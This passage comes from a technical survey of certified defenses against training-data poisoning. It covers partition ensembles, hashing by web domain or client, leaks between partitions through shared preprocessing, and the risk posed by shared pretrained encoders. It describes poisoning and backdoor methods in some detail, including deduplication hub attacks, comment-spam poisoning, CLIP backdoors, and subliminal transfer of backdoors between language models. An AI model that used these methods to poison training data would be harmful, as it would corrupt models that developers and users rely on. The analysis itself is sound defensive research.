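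Suppose the 50,000 images in the running example came from websites, and the test image has its usual radius of 9. If the largest domain supplied 10 images, the certificate does not cover even one malicious domain. If the largest four supplied 4, 3, 2 and 2 images, it covers any three malicious domains, since 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

Those numbers are for domains that the attacker created. If the attacker took over existing domains and replaced their images, each image counts twice, so twice the sum must stay within the radius. In the example with sizes 4, 3, 2 and 2, the certificate then covers only one domain.

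The conversion is slightly pessimistic because ten images change ten votes only if they land in ten different partitions. With 50 partitions, ten unrelated images would do so about 38% of the time, but an attacker who knows the hash function can always choose images that do.

The evaluator also has to know how many images each domain contributes. An evaluator can count them in a dataset that a developer has already collected, but a future attacker can put any number of images on a new domain, so the developer needs to cap how many to accept from each. With a cap of three, a radius of 9 images covers three new domains.

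Leaving trusted units out of the list can raise j considerably. If the biggest contributor is the developer's own photo archive, the evaluator might reasonably assume that no attacker controls it, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption too.

### Hashing by unit

A developer can avoid the conversion by hashing the name of the unit instead of the content of the point. If the hash depends only on the domain name, all images from one domain land in the same partition, and a malicious domain can change only one vote, however many images it supplies. The earlier proof still holds with "domain" in place of "point". If the regrouped ensemble still voted 31 to 12, the prediction would withstand nine malicious domains.

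When a new owner replaces a domain's images, this now counts as one change instead of two, because the domain name stays the same and the new images go into the same partition as the old ones. The nine domains could therefore be new, expired or a mixture.

The unit has to match what the attacker controls. In the expired-domain attack, the attacker controls the server that hosts the image, which may not be the website that displayed it, so the hash should use the image's address. It should also ignore subdomains, because a domain's owner can create as many as they like for free. Grouping too coarsely never invalidates the proof, since an attacker who controls only part of a unit still changes at most one vote.

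The same idea works well in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model. Each client trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model update to a server. A per-example certificate is useless here because one malicious client can poison any number of its own examples or send a harmful update. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the clients into groups by hashing their user IDs, which clients cannot change after registration, and trains a separate model with each group. The radius is half the gap in votes, as in DPA, but it is measured in clients.

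Cao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST for 1,000 clients in 500 groups when 100 clients are malicious. Those 100 clients hold about 6,000 of the 60,000 training images. A per-image certificate from 500 partitions could cover at most 250 insertions. A single shared model trained with the standard method of averaging the clients' updates has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

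A server can also draw the groups at random, as in bagging. If m of the n clients are malicious and each group has k clients, the share of groups with at least one malicious client is 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. To certify a prediction, the winning label's vote share must exceed the runner-up's by more than twice that share. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) used random groups to get a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. But as with small bagging ensembles, the vote shares are hard to estimate from only a few random groups. In the *FLCert* experiments on CIFAR-10, 20 groups were too few to certify predictions against even one malicious client.

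Certificates based on differential privacy also depend on the unit. Differential privacy is a property of randomized training that limits how much one record can affect the result. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small term δ. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, give the limits for a group of k records:

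> factor = e^(kε), added term = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, one record can raise a probability by a factor of 1.65, but a user with ten records can raise it by a factor of 148, and the added term δ grows 227-fold. Training can instead cap the size of each user's model update and add noise, so that each user counts once however many records they hold. Stronger privacy does not always give a larger certificate, because too much noise makes the model inaccurate and narrows the gap between its top prediction and the runner-up.

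### The costs of larger units

Web domains vary enormously in size, so hashing by domain produces very uneven partitions. LAION-400M had 5.6 million domains and about 73 images per domain on average, but the few that an attacker could buy for $60 held thousands each. Wikipedia is an extreme case because it supplied over 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an early language model. Hashing by domain would put all of that text in one partition. Edits to Wikipedia could then change only one vote, but the other models would not be trained on any of its articles.

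A developer cannot fix this by moving domains between partitions until the partitions are equal in size. Each domain's partition would then depend on the sizes of the other domains, so an attacker could move honest domains by adding images to a malicious one. Capping the number of images per domain is safe if the images kept are chosen using only that domain's data, but it discards the rest.

The data in each partition also becomes less varied. If most of the ship photos come from two websites, at most two base classifiers will learn much about ships. The federated experiments suggest how much this might matter, since certified accuracy on MNIST with 100 malicious clients was 81% when the examples were spread evenly but no higher than 74% when the clients' data differed more.

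Attackers can also register many identities. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) counted about 1.36 million attack domains that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal first detected between January and May 2026, excluding legitimate domains that attackers had compromised. Ten domains are enough to exceed a certified radius of 9, and at $10 each they cost about $100. Hashing by domain raises the price of an attack from almost nothing to $100, a modest improvement. Accounts that require a payment or an identity check would cost an attacker more. Cao and colleagues warn that in federated learning, one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones.

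Some attackers don't need to own any domains. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who uses software to post comments on other people's websites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

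An attacker who posted only on pages with comment sections would have a much higher success rate, roughly 4% per comment. Ten successes would take about 250 comments, and if those ten were on different domains, they would exceed a radius of 9 domains. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so protections against bots might lower the success rate. Hashing by domain would still not confine the attacker, because the comments belong to a different unit than the pages around them. If the text-extraction software could reliably separate comments from pages, the developer could put all comments in one partition, where they could change only one vote.

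Cooperation among website owners creates the same problem. Poison Fountain, one of the services Zhang and colleagues studied, lets any owner forward crawlers to a central feed of poisoned text and code. If ten owners joined, the same attacker's material would arrive from ten domains. There is little evidence of this so far. The three sites whose output Zhang and colleagues found in the archive all belonged to the tools' developers, and the one independent Poison Fountain site they checked was not in the archive.

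### Near-duplicates

Counting points can also overstate the attacker's effort when many of the points are nearly the same. DPA's pixel-sum hash puts exact copies in the same partition, but an attacker could alter ten copies imperceptibly so that they land in ten different partitions.

Copies can also spread without the attacker's help, when other websites repost an image and resize or compress it. Hashing by domain does not solve this because the reposts are on other domains. Duplicates are also common in crawled text. One site that Zhang and colleagues traced served the same pages at many addresses, including one page at 13, so 179 archived captures contained only 55 distinct documents.

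Grouping near-duplicates into clusters before hashing, and sending each cluster to one partition, would limit the copies to changing one vote in total. But ordinary clustering breaks the proof, because Levine and Feizi require a point's partition to depend on that point alone, and a point's cluster also depends on its neighbors.

An attacker could exploit partitioning by duplicate cluster. Suppose the method links any two images that are similar enough, treats all linked images as one cluster, and hashes the first image in sorted order to choose the cluster's partition. A single new image that resembles images in two clusters from different partitions merges them, and one cluster moves to the other's partition. Both partitions change, so one insertion can flip two votes. If an image could be made similar enough to ten clusters in ten partitions, it could flip ten votes by itself and defeat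 a supposed radius of 9. Deleting an image that is the only link between parts of a cluster could do similar damage.

The safe alternative is to compute a fingerprint from each image separately and hash that. For example, a developer could shrink the image to a few gray squares and round their brightness. Each image's partition again depends only on that image, so the theorem holds, and most reposts will share a fingerprint with the original. The radius is then measured in fingerprints, which don't always match the clusters a person would see, because an attacker can still make near-copies whose brightness values round differently.

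Even a good fingerprint is less useful against generated text. Poison Fountain generates a new response for every request, and all 14 of its archived captures were different. Against such an attacker, it is better to count poisons by their source than by their content.

### Counting time instead of poisons

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures an attack by time rather than by the number of points or identities. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is how long it lasted. The attacker can add or remove any amount of data during that time. The main assumption is that the attacker cannot forge the dates.

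Their defense trains a new base classifier each period, say a month, on the latest n months of data, and the latest k classifiers vote. An attack that began within the last τ months can affect only the τ newest classifiers. The prediction therefore stands if the winning class leads every other class by at least τ votes among the older classifiers, or by τ + 1 over a class that would win a tie. With 24 monthly classifiers and an attack that began within the last eight months, 16 classifiers are unaffected, and a lead of nine votes among them is enough however ties are broken.

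An attack lasting τ months can affect τ + n − 1 consecutive classifiers, because each month's data goes into n of them. The evaluator does not know when the attack started, so the condition has to hold for every possible starting month.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting 191,939 news headlines from 2012 through 2017 into 41 categories. Using 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of data, they certified a sizable share of predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Splitting the data by month reduced accuracy very little, because the news changes quickly. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on the latest year. Accuracy would probably fall more with data that ages more slowly.

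The date for each item has to be when the developer first received its content. If a developer downloads images from an old list and uses the list's date, an image that an attacker swapped in yesterday will appear to be years old. If the developer downloaded everything at once, all the data has the same date and the method gives no protection.

An attacker can also keep poisoning data for longer than the certificate covers. Common Crawl captured pages from the largest site in Zhang and colleagues' study in early 2025 and was still capturing them in 2026, longer than the 6 to 9 months that Wang and Feizi could certify.

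## Finding computations that all partitions share

The DPA proof holds only if each base classifier depends on its own partition and on nothing computed from the others, whether the certificate counts images, domains or clients. Levine and Feizi found that the image classifier code they built on, from a 2018 project by Spyros Gidaris and colleagues, did not meet this condition. The code normalized the images before training by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, and it took both constants from the entire training set even when it trained a model on a small subset. Levine and Feizi call this a minor error, and they corrected it by calculating the constants separately for each partition.

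The error matters little for measuring accuracy, because 1,000 photos have nearly the same average as 50,000, but it invalidates a certificate. If the 50-model ensemble in the running example had kept the shared constants, inserting one image would change them, and therefore the input to all 50 models. A single poison could then change every vote, so the radius for the image with 31 votes against 12 would be zero instead of 9, and it would be zero even for an image with a unanimous vote.

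Adding a white image to 50,000 ordinary photos would probably change few votes, because it raises their average brightness by only about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the DPA theorem assumes nothing about how a base classifier responds to its data, so its guarantee doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. An evaluator who assumes that most votes survive because the change is small no longer has a proof of robustness.

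Shared scaling does more harm when nothing limits the values. Some pipelines rescale each column so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. If the honest values run from 0 to 100 and an attacker inserts one record with the value 1,000,000, all the honest values end up between 0 and 0.0001. Every model in the ensemble could then learn far less from that column.

### Leaks in ordinary pipelines

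A leak between partitions is any way a training point affects a base classifier trained on a different partition. Most leaks come from routine steps that developers run on the full dataset before splitting it.

| Step run on the pooled data | What one inserted point can do |
|---|---|
| Filling in missing values with column averages | Change every filled-in value |
| Building a vocabulary from words that appear at least five times | Supply a word's fifth appearance, which adds it to every model's vocabulary |
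| Training a tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments a language model reads | Change how every model's text is split |
| Selecting the features that best predict the label | Swap one feature for another in every model |
| Removing near-duplicates | Delete similar points in many partitions |
| Keeping the 50,000 images with the highest quality scores | Push one image out of another partition |

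Research on differential privacy shows that such steps can break a proof in practice. Differential privacy also depends on limiting the effect of a single record, and developers often deduplicate their data before training. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that deduplicating before differentially private training "completely invalidates" the guarantee. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) cites measurements from that paper in which deduplication made the privacy parameter more than five times worse.

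The attack exploits the way software recognizes near-duplicates. A neural network turns each image into a vector, and two images count as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least some threshold α. Debenedetti and colleagues choose one photo as a hub and construct other images, called spokes, around it. Each spoke has similarity α to the hub but only α² to any other spoke. With a threshold of 0.9, the similarity between spokes is 0.81, so the software keeps them all if the hub is absent. If the hub is present, every spoke duplicates it, and a rule that deletes all duplicated images removes every spoke. With d-dimensional vectors, the attacker can construct up to d − 1 spokes. The attacker inserts the spokes into the training data and checks whether the finished model has learned them. If it has not, the hub photo was probably in the training data too.

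An attacker could use the same geometry in reverse against a partition ensemble, by inserting a hub among honest images. If the rule then deletes ten honest images from ten different partitions, ten training sets change, which exceeds a certified radius of 9. The rule would also delete the inserted image, so no model would train on it. Whether a single image can do this depends on how many similar images the honest data contains.

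Removing exact copies is harmless if the hash always sends identical points to the same partition, since the deletion then affects only that partition. Filters that look for poisons are not harmless. Debenedetti and colleagues describe similar attacks on several of them, because whether such a filter keeps a point often depends on the other points. A developer who adds a sanitization step in front of DPA for extra safety may therefore void the certificate. (Some outlier filters have error bounds of their own, which a later section covers.)

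### SS-DPA and its trusted images

SS-DPA, the semi-supervised variant of DPA for label-flipping attacks, deliberately shares computations between base classifiers. It assumes that the attacker cannot change the images, so anything computed from the images alone is the same for the clean and poisoned datasets, and every base classifier can safely use it.

On CIFAR-10, the base classifiers share a network that Levine and Feizi train with SimCLR to match two distorted versions of the same image. The network converts each image into a list of features, and each base classifier is a linear model trained on those features and the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, each classifier learns from 50 labels, or about five per class. The base classifiers are still right 75.83% of the time, compared with 23.20% in ordinary DPA. Their higher accuracy allows the ensemble to reach 89.02%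 accuracy and a median radius of 392 label flips.

For the easier task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi sort all 13,007 training images into two clusters without using labels, and then give each base classifier a single label. In effect, the classifiers use the labels only to vote on which cluster is which digit. The ensemble classifies 95.5% of test images correctly, and all of those predictions are certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training set.

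Neither certificate covers even one inserted image. On CIFAR-10, an extra image would slightly change the shared features and shift the sorted order that determines the partitions. If it were inserted halfway down the list, the first 25,000 images would stay in their partitions and the other 25,000 would move to the next one, so each partition would keep about half of its 50 labels and exchange the rest.

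Sorting the images adds little. When Levine and Feizi assigned them by hash instead, the median radius fell only from 392 to 387, and accuracy rose slightly to 89.11%. But poisoned images would still affect every partition through the shared features, which account for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary DPA.

The SS-DPA theorem also requires that no image appear twice in the training set. Suppose a photo appears once as "cat" (class 3) and once as "dog" (class 5), and the sort breaks ties by class number. The copies are next to each other in the list, so they go to neighboring partitions. If an attacker changes "cat" to "horse" (class 7), the copies swap positions. The "dog" copy moves to the partition that had the "cat" copy, and the "horse" copy goes to the partition that had the "dog" copy. One flip has changed two partitions, but the theorem allows for only one.

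Levine and Feizi checked that their datasets contain no repeated images. If a dataset does have repeats, they suggest treating all copies of an image as one point with a set of labels. The copies then stay in one partition, and the radius counts an image with changed labels once, however many copies it has. Preprocessing can also create repeats. Levine and Feizi shrink their traffic-sign photos to 48 by 48 pixels, which could make two different photos identical, so they sort the original photos.

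Mohgaonkar and colleagues, whose more recent certificates use the internals of the base classifiers, also assume that the unlabeled images are trustworthy, and on that basis they reuse the features that Levine and Feizi trained. This assumption is reasonable for a company that hires contractors to label its own photo archive, but not for public uploads, where the person who supplies the label usually supplies the image too.

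*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* turns this into a general rule. It divides the dataset into a part known to be clean and a part that an attacker may have poisoned. Every base classifier and the rule that assigns the other objects to partitions may use all of the clean part. An evaluator can therefore check whether each shared step reads anything outside the clean part.

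### Testing for leaks by changing one point

The evaluator starts by drawing a dependency graph from the raw data to each of the 50 models, with arrows from each file or value to every computation that uses it, and from each computation to its results. If a computation reads untrusted data from several partitions and its result reaches more than one model, there is a leak. The graph should include the rule that assigns points to partitions and any filtering done before the developer received the data.

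People forget steps when they draw such graphs, so the evaluator should also test the pipeline:

1. Run the whole pipeline twice on the same raw data and compare the weights of each model. They should match exactly. If they don't, training is not deterministic, and the test cannot distinguish a leak from chance.
2. Add or remove one point in the raw data and run everything again from the start, without reusing saved files.
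3. Count the models whose weights changed.

With hashed partitions, adding or removing one point should change only one model. If more than one changes, there is a leak. The original normalization code would probably have changed all 50. If no model changes, a filter may have discarded the point or the pipeline may have reused an old file, and the evaluator has to repeat the test. Editing a point is a less clear test because the edited image can move to another partition and legitimately change two models.

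The test is quick for small models. Levine and Feizi report that training on each of 50 CIFAR-10 partitions takes about 1.5 minutes, so a full run takes about 75 minutes on one GPU. For larger models, the evaluator can stop before training and compare checksums of the prepared data in each partition. This finds leaks in the preprocessing but not in the training code.

### What the test can miss

Many shared steps react only to certain test points. Deduplication, for example, leaves the other partitions unchanged if the test image resembles no other image. Rounding can also hide a leak. If the code rounds the average brightness of 50,000 photos to four decimal places, adding a white image changes the rounded value only about one time in ten. The evaluator should therefore choose test points that suit the steps in the graph, such as an extreme value for a scaling step, a near-copy of images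 in several partitions for deduplication, or a document containing words one appearance short of the threshold for a vocabulary step.

The test also misses constants that someone calculated earlier and typed into the code. Many CIFAR-10 programs hard-code the dataset's average color values. Rerunning such a program does not recalculate them, so the test finds only one changed model. But the averages came from all 50,000 training images, so any poisons already among those images have affected every model. The evaluator has to find out where each constant came from. The test likewise misses choices that people made after looking at pooled data, such as settings tuned on a shared validation set. A later section discusses these choices.

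Some leaks affect predictions without changing any weights. A developer might normalize each model's training images with constants from its own partition but normalize test images with constants from the whole dataset. One poison would then slightly alter the test images for all 50 models. To catch this, the evaluator should compare the models' votes on test images as well as their weights. Preferably, the evaluator should also compare the scores behind the votes, since a small shift may not flip a vote.

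The theorem covers every possible poison, which no number of test points can do, so the guarantee has to rest on the dependency graph. The test is a way to find mistakes in that graph.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to run the step separately on each partition, as Levine and Feizi did with normalization. Each model must then apply its own constants to the test image. How well this works depends on how much data the step needs. A thousand images are enough to compute an average, but one-fiftieth of a text collection may contain too few examples of rare words to build a good vocabulary. Deduplicating within each partition doesn't remove near-copies that are in different partitions.

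Steps that process each point separately avoid the problem. Levine and Feizi applied histogram equalization, which evens out the brightness values within each image, to their traffic-sign photos. With 50 partitions, it raised accuracy from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median radius from 20 to 23.

Models can also generate extra training labels from the data in their own partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks* has each model label additional nodes with its most confident predictions, then train on them. The graph is trusted in this setting, so every model can use it, but each model's predictions depend only on the labels in its own partition. On a citation network with 80 partitions and about ten labels in each, ordinary partitioning reduced accuracy to around 40%. Training on the predictions raised it back to between 70% and 80%.

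If a step has to stay shared, the developer can count it in the bound. The theorem in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks* guarantees a prediction as long as

> (number of partitions one point can affect) × (attack size) ≤ radius

where the radius is the usual half of the gap in votes. Suppose a fixed rule scores each image by itself, and the pipeline keeps the 50,000 images with the highest scores. An inserted image can enter one partition and push an image out of another, so it affects at most two. The running example's radius of 9 then covers four insertions. Normalization affects all 50 partitions, and since 50 models can never produce a radius above 25, counting it leaves nothing to certify.

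Limited sharing can even raise the radius. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* splits CIFAR-10 into 1,600 small partitions and trains 1,600 models, each on 32 of them. A poison reaches 32 models, or 2% of the vote, the same share as one model out of 50. But the evaluator knows which 32 models a poison in a given partition would reach and how they vote now. Poisoning those that already vote for the runner-up cannot help it further, so the bound can be tighter. This accounts for the gain of up to 3.87 percentage points on CIFAR-10, though the method requires training 32 times as many models.

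Certificates based on differential privacy can tolerate more sharing because they can account for the size of a change. Hu and colleagues measure how many points in the processed data a single changed record can alter, and how far the most affected point can move. The product of these two numbers bounds the shift that the training noise has to hide. Normalization alters every point only slightly, so it may weaken the guarantee very little, whereas treating all n points as completely changed would make the privacy parameter about n times larger. Noise can also be added to the shared step itself, but Hu and colleagues warn that this can require more data than the private training does, and that designing new private algorithms is error-prone.

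The remaining repair is to set the shared values using data that the attacker could not have touched. This is easy for normalization, since a developer can subtract 0.5 from every pixel value. For a tokenizer, it may be the only practical choice. Ghitu and Wicker combine 20 language models by voting on each token, so the models need a common vocabulary and each partition cannot have its own tokenizer. Hu and colleagues note that this approach depends on having good public data. It also makes the certificate depend on whoever controlled that data, which is a much larger problem when the outside component is an entire pretrained model.

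## Pretrained models inside a certified defense

Many certified defenses start from a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on other data to turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called features. Each base classifier then only has to learn how those features relate to the labels in its own partition, which takes far fewer examples than training from scratch. But all the base classifiers share the encoder, and a certificate for the partitioned data does not cover the encoder's training data or the people who built the encoder.

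### Why small partitions need pretraining

Training from scratch on small partitions can greatly reduce accuracy. When Wang and Feizi split 1.3 million ImageNet photos among 16 networks, accuracy fell to 18.3%, from 52.5% for one network trained on all the photos.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how many poisons any defense can tolerate. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a certain input right, the conjectured limit for a training set of N points is N/n poisons, up to a constant factor. The paper proves this for a few simplified tasks. It also shows that DPA comes within a constant factor of the limit if its base classifiers are the most efficient learners available. A learner that needs a tenth of the data should therefore let a defense tolerate about ten times as many poisons.

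The paper tested this with better data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). On CIFAR-10, the base classifiers needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the attack size DPA could certify against roughly doubled. On traffic signs, the certified attack size more than tripled.

Pretraining also reduces the amount of data needed. Jia and colleagues used features from Inception-v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, for bagging on CIFAR-10 with only 100 images per sample. Using these features significantly raised certified accuracy. They explicitly assume that the pretrained classifier is not poisoned.

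*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) relies on the encoder even more. It uses OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 encoders to classify images from as few as five labeled examples per class. For each class, it measures how far the test image's features are from those of each labeled example, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average. A few poisoned examples cannot move a trimmed average very far, so the method can be certified without voting. It certifies more than DPA or bagging on the same encoders, but a faulty encoder would distort every distance it uses.

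### What the certificate proves about a shared encoder

Let D be the fine-tuning dataset and g the encoder. Each base classifier depends on g and on its own partition of D. The DPA theorem guarantees that if D′, a poisoned version of D, is within the radius, the predictions from (D, g) and (D′, g) match. The theorem does not compare g with the encoder the developer would have had without an attack.

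Suppose the 50-model ensemble uses a backdoored encoder that gives any image with a small patch the features of an airplane. All 50 base classifiers learn from clean images to label those features "airplane", so they all vote "airplane" when they see a truck with the patch. The prediction's radius is 25, the highest possible with 50 models. The certificate is valid because no set of 25 or fewer changes to the fine-tuning data could alter the prediction. But the prediction is still the one the attacker wanted, so a large radius is not evidence that the encoder is free of backdoors.

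The strength of the certificate's guarantee depends on where the encoder came from. If the developer trained it on data that no attacker could have touched, such as photos taken by the company's own staff, g would be the same with or without an attack. The certificate then gives the same guarantee as it would without pretraining. For the image with 31 votes against 12, no combination of up to nine insertions or deletions can change the prediction.

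If the encoder learned from scraped web data, the certificate proves only that nine changes to the fine-tuning data cannot alter the prediction of an ensemble built on this particular encoder. One page in the scrape could in principle influence all 50 votes, so the radius for both datasets together is zero. An image that an attacker posts online can also end up in both the scrape and the fine-tuning data. The certificate counts it as one change to one partition, even though it can also affect the other 49 models through the encoder. Without that image the encoder would have been different too, so the developer can't conclude that clean data would have given the same prediction.

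Downloaded weights may have been trained on poisoned data, or someone may have changed them directly. The supplier, or anyone able to replace the file, can choose any g, and a bound on the number of poisoned examples does not limit them. Testing the file may not reveal the change. *SafeNet* (2022) cites a method by Goldwasser and colleagues for planting backdoors that no defense can detect. The certificate still rules out small attacks by outsiders who can alter only the fine-tuning data, but it does not protect against the supplier.

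### Attacks on pretraining

Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that an attack on an encoder can need very few poisons. They trained CLIP models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar features, on about 3 million captioned images from the web. To make a model mistake one chosen photo for a basketball, for example, they added copies of the photo with various captions about basketball. They varied the captions because the model could fit copies that all had the same caption by changing that caption's features instead of the photo's. With many captions, changing the photo's features is easier.

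Three such poisons among the 3 million examples made the model assign the attacker's label 40% of the time. On a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

Carlini and Terzis created a backdoor by putting a small checkerboard patch on many different images and giving them captions for the target class. With 300 poisons, or 0.01% of the dataset, the model gave images with the patch the attacker's label about half the time. Pairs of images with the patch had an average feature similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) still uses the same threat model and experimental setup.

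These results come from using CLIP directly, by comparing an image's features with those of a text such as "a photo of a basketball". A certified ensemble instead trains new classifiers on the features. Carlini and Terzis also trained a linear classifier on the features of 50,000 random ImageNet images. The attacker had no access to these images, but the attack on a single photo fooled the classifier whenever it fooled CLIP used directly. The backdoor sometimes worked on CLIP used directly but not on the linear classifier, and Carlini and Terzis leave the reason as an open question.

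Language models are exposed in a similar way. The 250 documents that were enough for the attack by Souly and colleagues were also pretraining data, so a certificate for fine-tuning data would not count any of them. Ghitu and Wicker state explicitly that their certificate for models trained on human preferences covers only manipulation of the preference dataset.

### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

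Fine-tuning on clean data might remove a backdoor, but the DPA theorem doesn't imply that it will. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested several backdoored encoders after training on new tasks. It also poisoned the data for the new tasks, but measured the two backdoors separately. Without a defense, one backdoor planted with BadEncoder, an attack from 2021, still worked about 98% of the time on photos of house numbers. A different encoder attack worked only about 34% of the time on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Because survival varies so much, an evaluator can't assume that a backdoor will persist or disappear in an untested combination of encoder and task.

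Base classifiers in a certified ensemble are probably less likely than most classifiers to lose a backdoor inherited from a pretrained model. Each one trains on a small partition of the data, and many defenses freeze the encoder. Ghitu and Wicker trained each of their 500 models on 100 examples. Training on so few examples seems unlikely to erase a backdoor learned from a whole pretraining corpus, but this is a guess because they did not test it.

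No published study seems to have run a partition ensemble on a deliberately poisoned encoder. Wang and colleagues ran DPA and bagging on CLIP and DINOv2, but they assumed both encoders were trustworthy and left compromised ones to future work. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) tested bagging against poisoned pretraining data, but gave each base classifier its own encoder, so the votes did not depend on a shared one. *BadEncoder* (2021) tested its backdoor against PatchGuard, a certified defense that limits the effect of a patch on a test image. The attack succeeded less often, but certified accuracy was zero in every test. The paper suggests that certified accuracy was zero because PatchGuard's bound is loose.

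The claim that a certified ensemble's votes would fail together is therefore an inference. It is strong for attacks on a single photo, because Carlini and Terzis found that a classifier trained on clean data inherits the encoder's error. It is weaker for backdoors, because some might fool only part of the ensemble. However, the theorem takes the encoder as given, so it clearly provides no guarantee against a poisoned encoder.

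### Models that label or write the training data

A shared model can also influence the ensemble through the training data. Suppose a developer has one vision model label all 50,000 images in the running example, and an attacker has trained that model to label fire engines as airplanes. If there are 600 fire engines, hashing spreads them over all 50 partitions, about 12 in each. The certificate covers at most nine label flips, but 600 labels are wrong, even though the attacker has not inserted, deleted or edited anything in the dataset.

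The theorem still protects against attackers who upload images if the labeling model is fixed and labels each image separately. If the labeling model were trained on the same uploads, an image in one partition could affect the labels in others.

A model that writes the training data has even more influence, and the effects can be hard to see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, sometimes showed the same obsession after training on the numbers alone.

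*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) showed that a backdoor can spread this way. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students were trained on about 90,000 of its number sequences, which contained no names and no French. They then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and never on prompts with male names or no names. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

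Inspecting or filtering such data may not help much. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) trained a classifier to sort model-written text into five classes, one for clean text and one for each of four biases in the model that wrote it, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom. After training on 12,000 examples per class, the classifier was right only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Between 4,266 and 11,965 poisoned examples per bias passed the filter.

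Subliminal learning has limits that matter for an ensemble. Cloud and colleagues found it only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this. A teacher trained to count letters improved students that shared its base model, but a student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the two models need nearly the same internal structure for the student to connect small shifts in the data with the same trait. This explanation also fits the finding that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect.

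In a certified ensemble of language models, all base classifiers usually start from the same model. If the generator also comes from that model, every student meets the condition for the known effect, which should mostly disappear if the generator comes from another family. Using a generator from another family is an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect against generated text that is openly wrong or contains an ordinary backdoor.

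Partitioning might weaken the transfer, because each base classifier sees only part of the generated data. The French backdoor spread from 90,000 sequences only when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number. When students saw only the numbers, the first French answers appeared after about 3.4 million training examples. If an ensemble of 50 models divided 4.5 million sequences, each model would get 90,000, which is probably too few for the backdoor to spread through the numbers alone. But 11,000 ordinary answers from the letter-counting teacher raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, so some traits could spread even within small partitions, though none of these experiments used a certified ensemble.

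*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Even if that is right, it offers little reassurance here, because Ghitu and Wicker use LoRA to train their certified ensemble for calling software tools. LoRA may make the problem easier to find, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the added weights without access to the training data.

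A biased model can influence training data without writing any of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes a setup in which a model told to love owls only selects which existing examples another model will train on. From one data source, it keeps the top 5% of the examples it scores positively. An evaluator should therefore look for models that score or filter data as well as those that label or generate it.

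If an attacker can poison the data through the generator, a developer can hash by generator, just as one can hash by web domain. This requires many independent generators, because data from a single generator would all go to one partition.

### Certify the encoder, use several, or trust it

The most complete solution is to certify pretraining as well, so that the radius covers both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The developer splits both datasets with the same hash function, and model i learns only from partition i of each. A poisoned image can then change only one vote, even if it appears in both datasets, as long as the two copies have the same hash value.

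This gives up much of the benefit of pretraining, because each encoder learns from a fraction of the data. Certifying even one prediction against the 300 poisons in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor would take at least 600 encoders, each trained on about 5,000 of the 3 million captioned images. *PoisonedEncoder* used 100 encoders with 500 images each. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that aggregation can require thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

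Methods that certify a single training run would avoid the split, but they are far from handling a large encoder. Sosnin and colleagues developed one that tracks how far poisons could move a model's weights. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, its bounds become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and researchers have tested it only on small networks.

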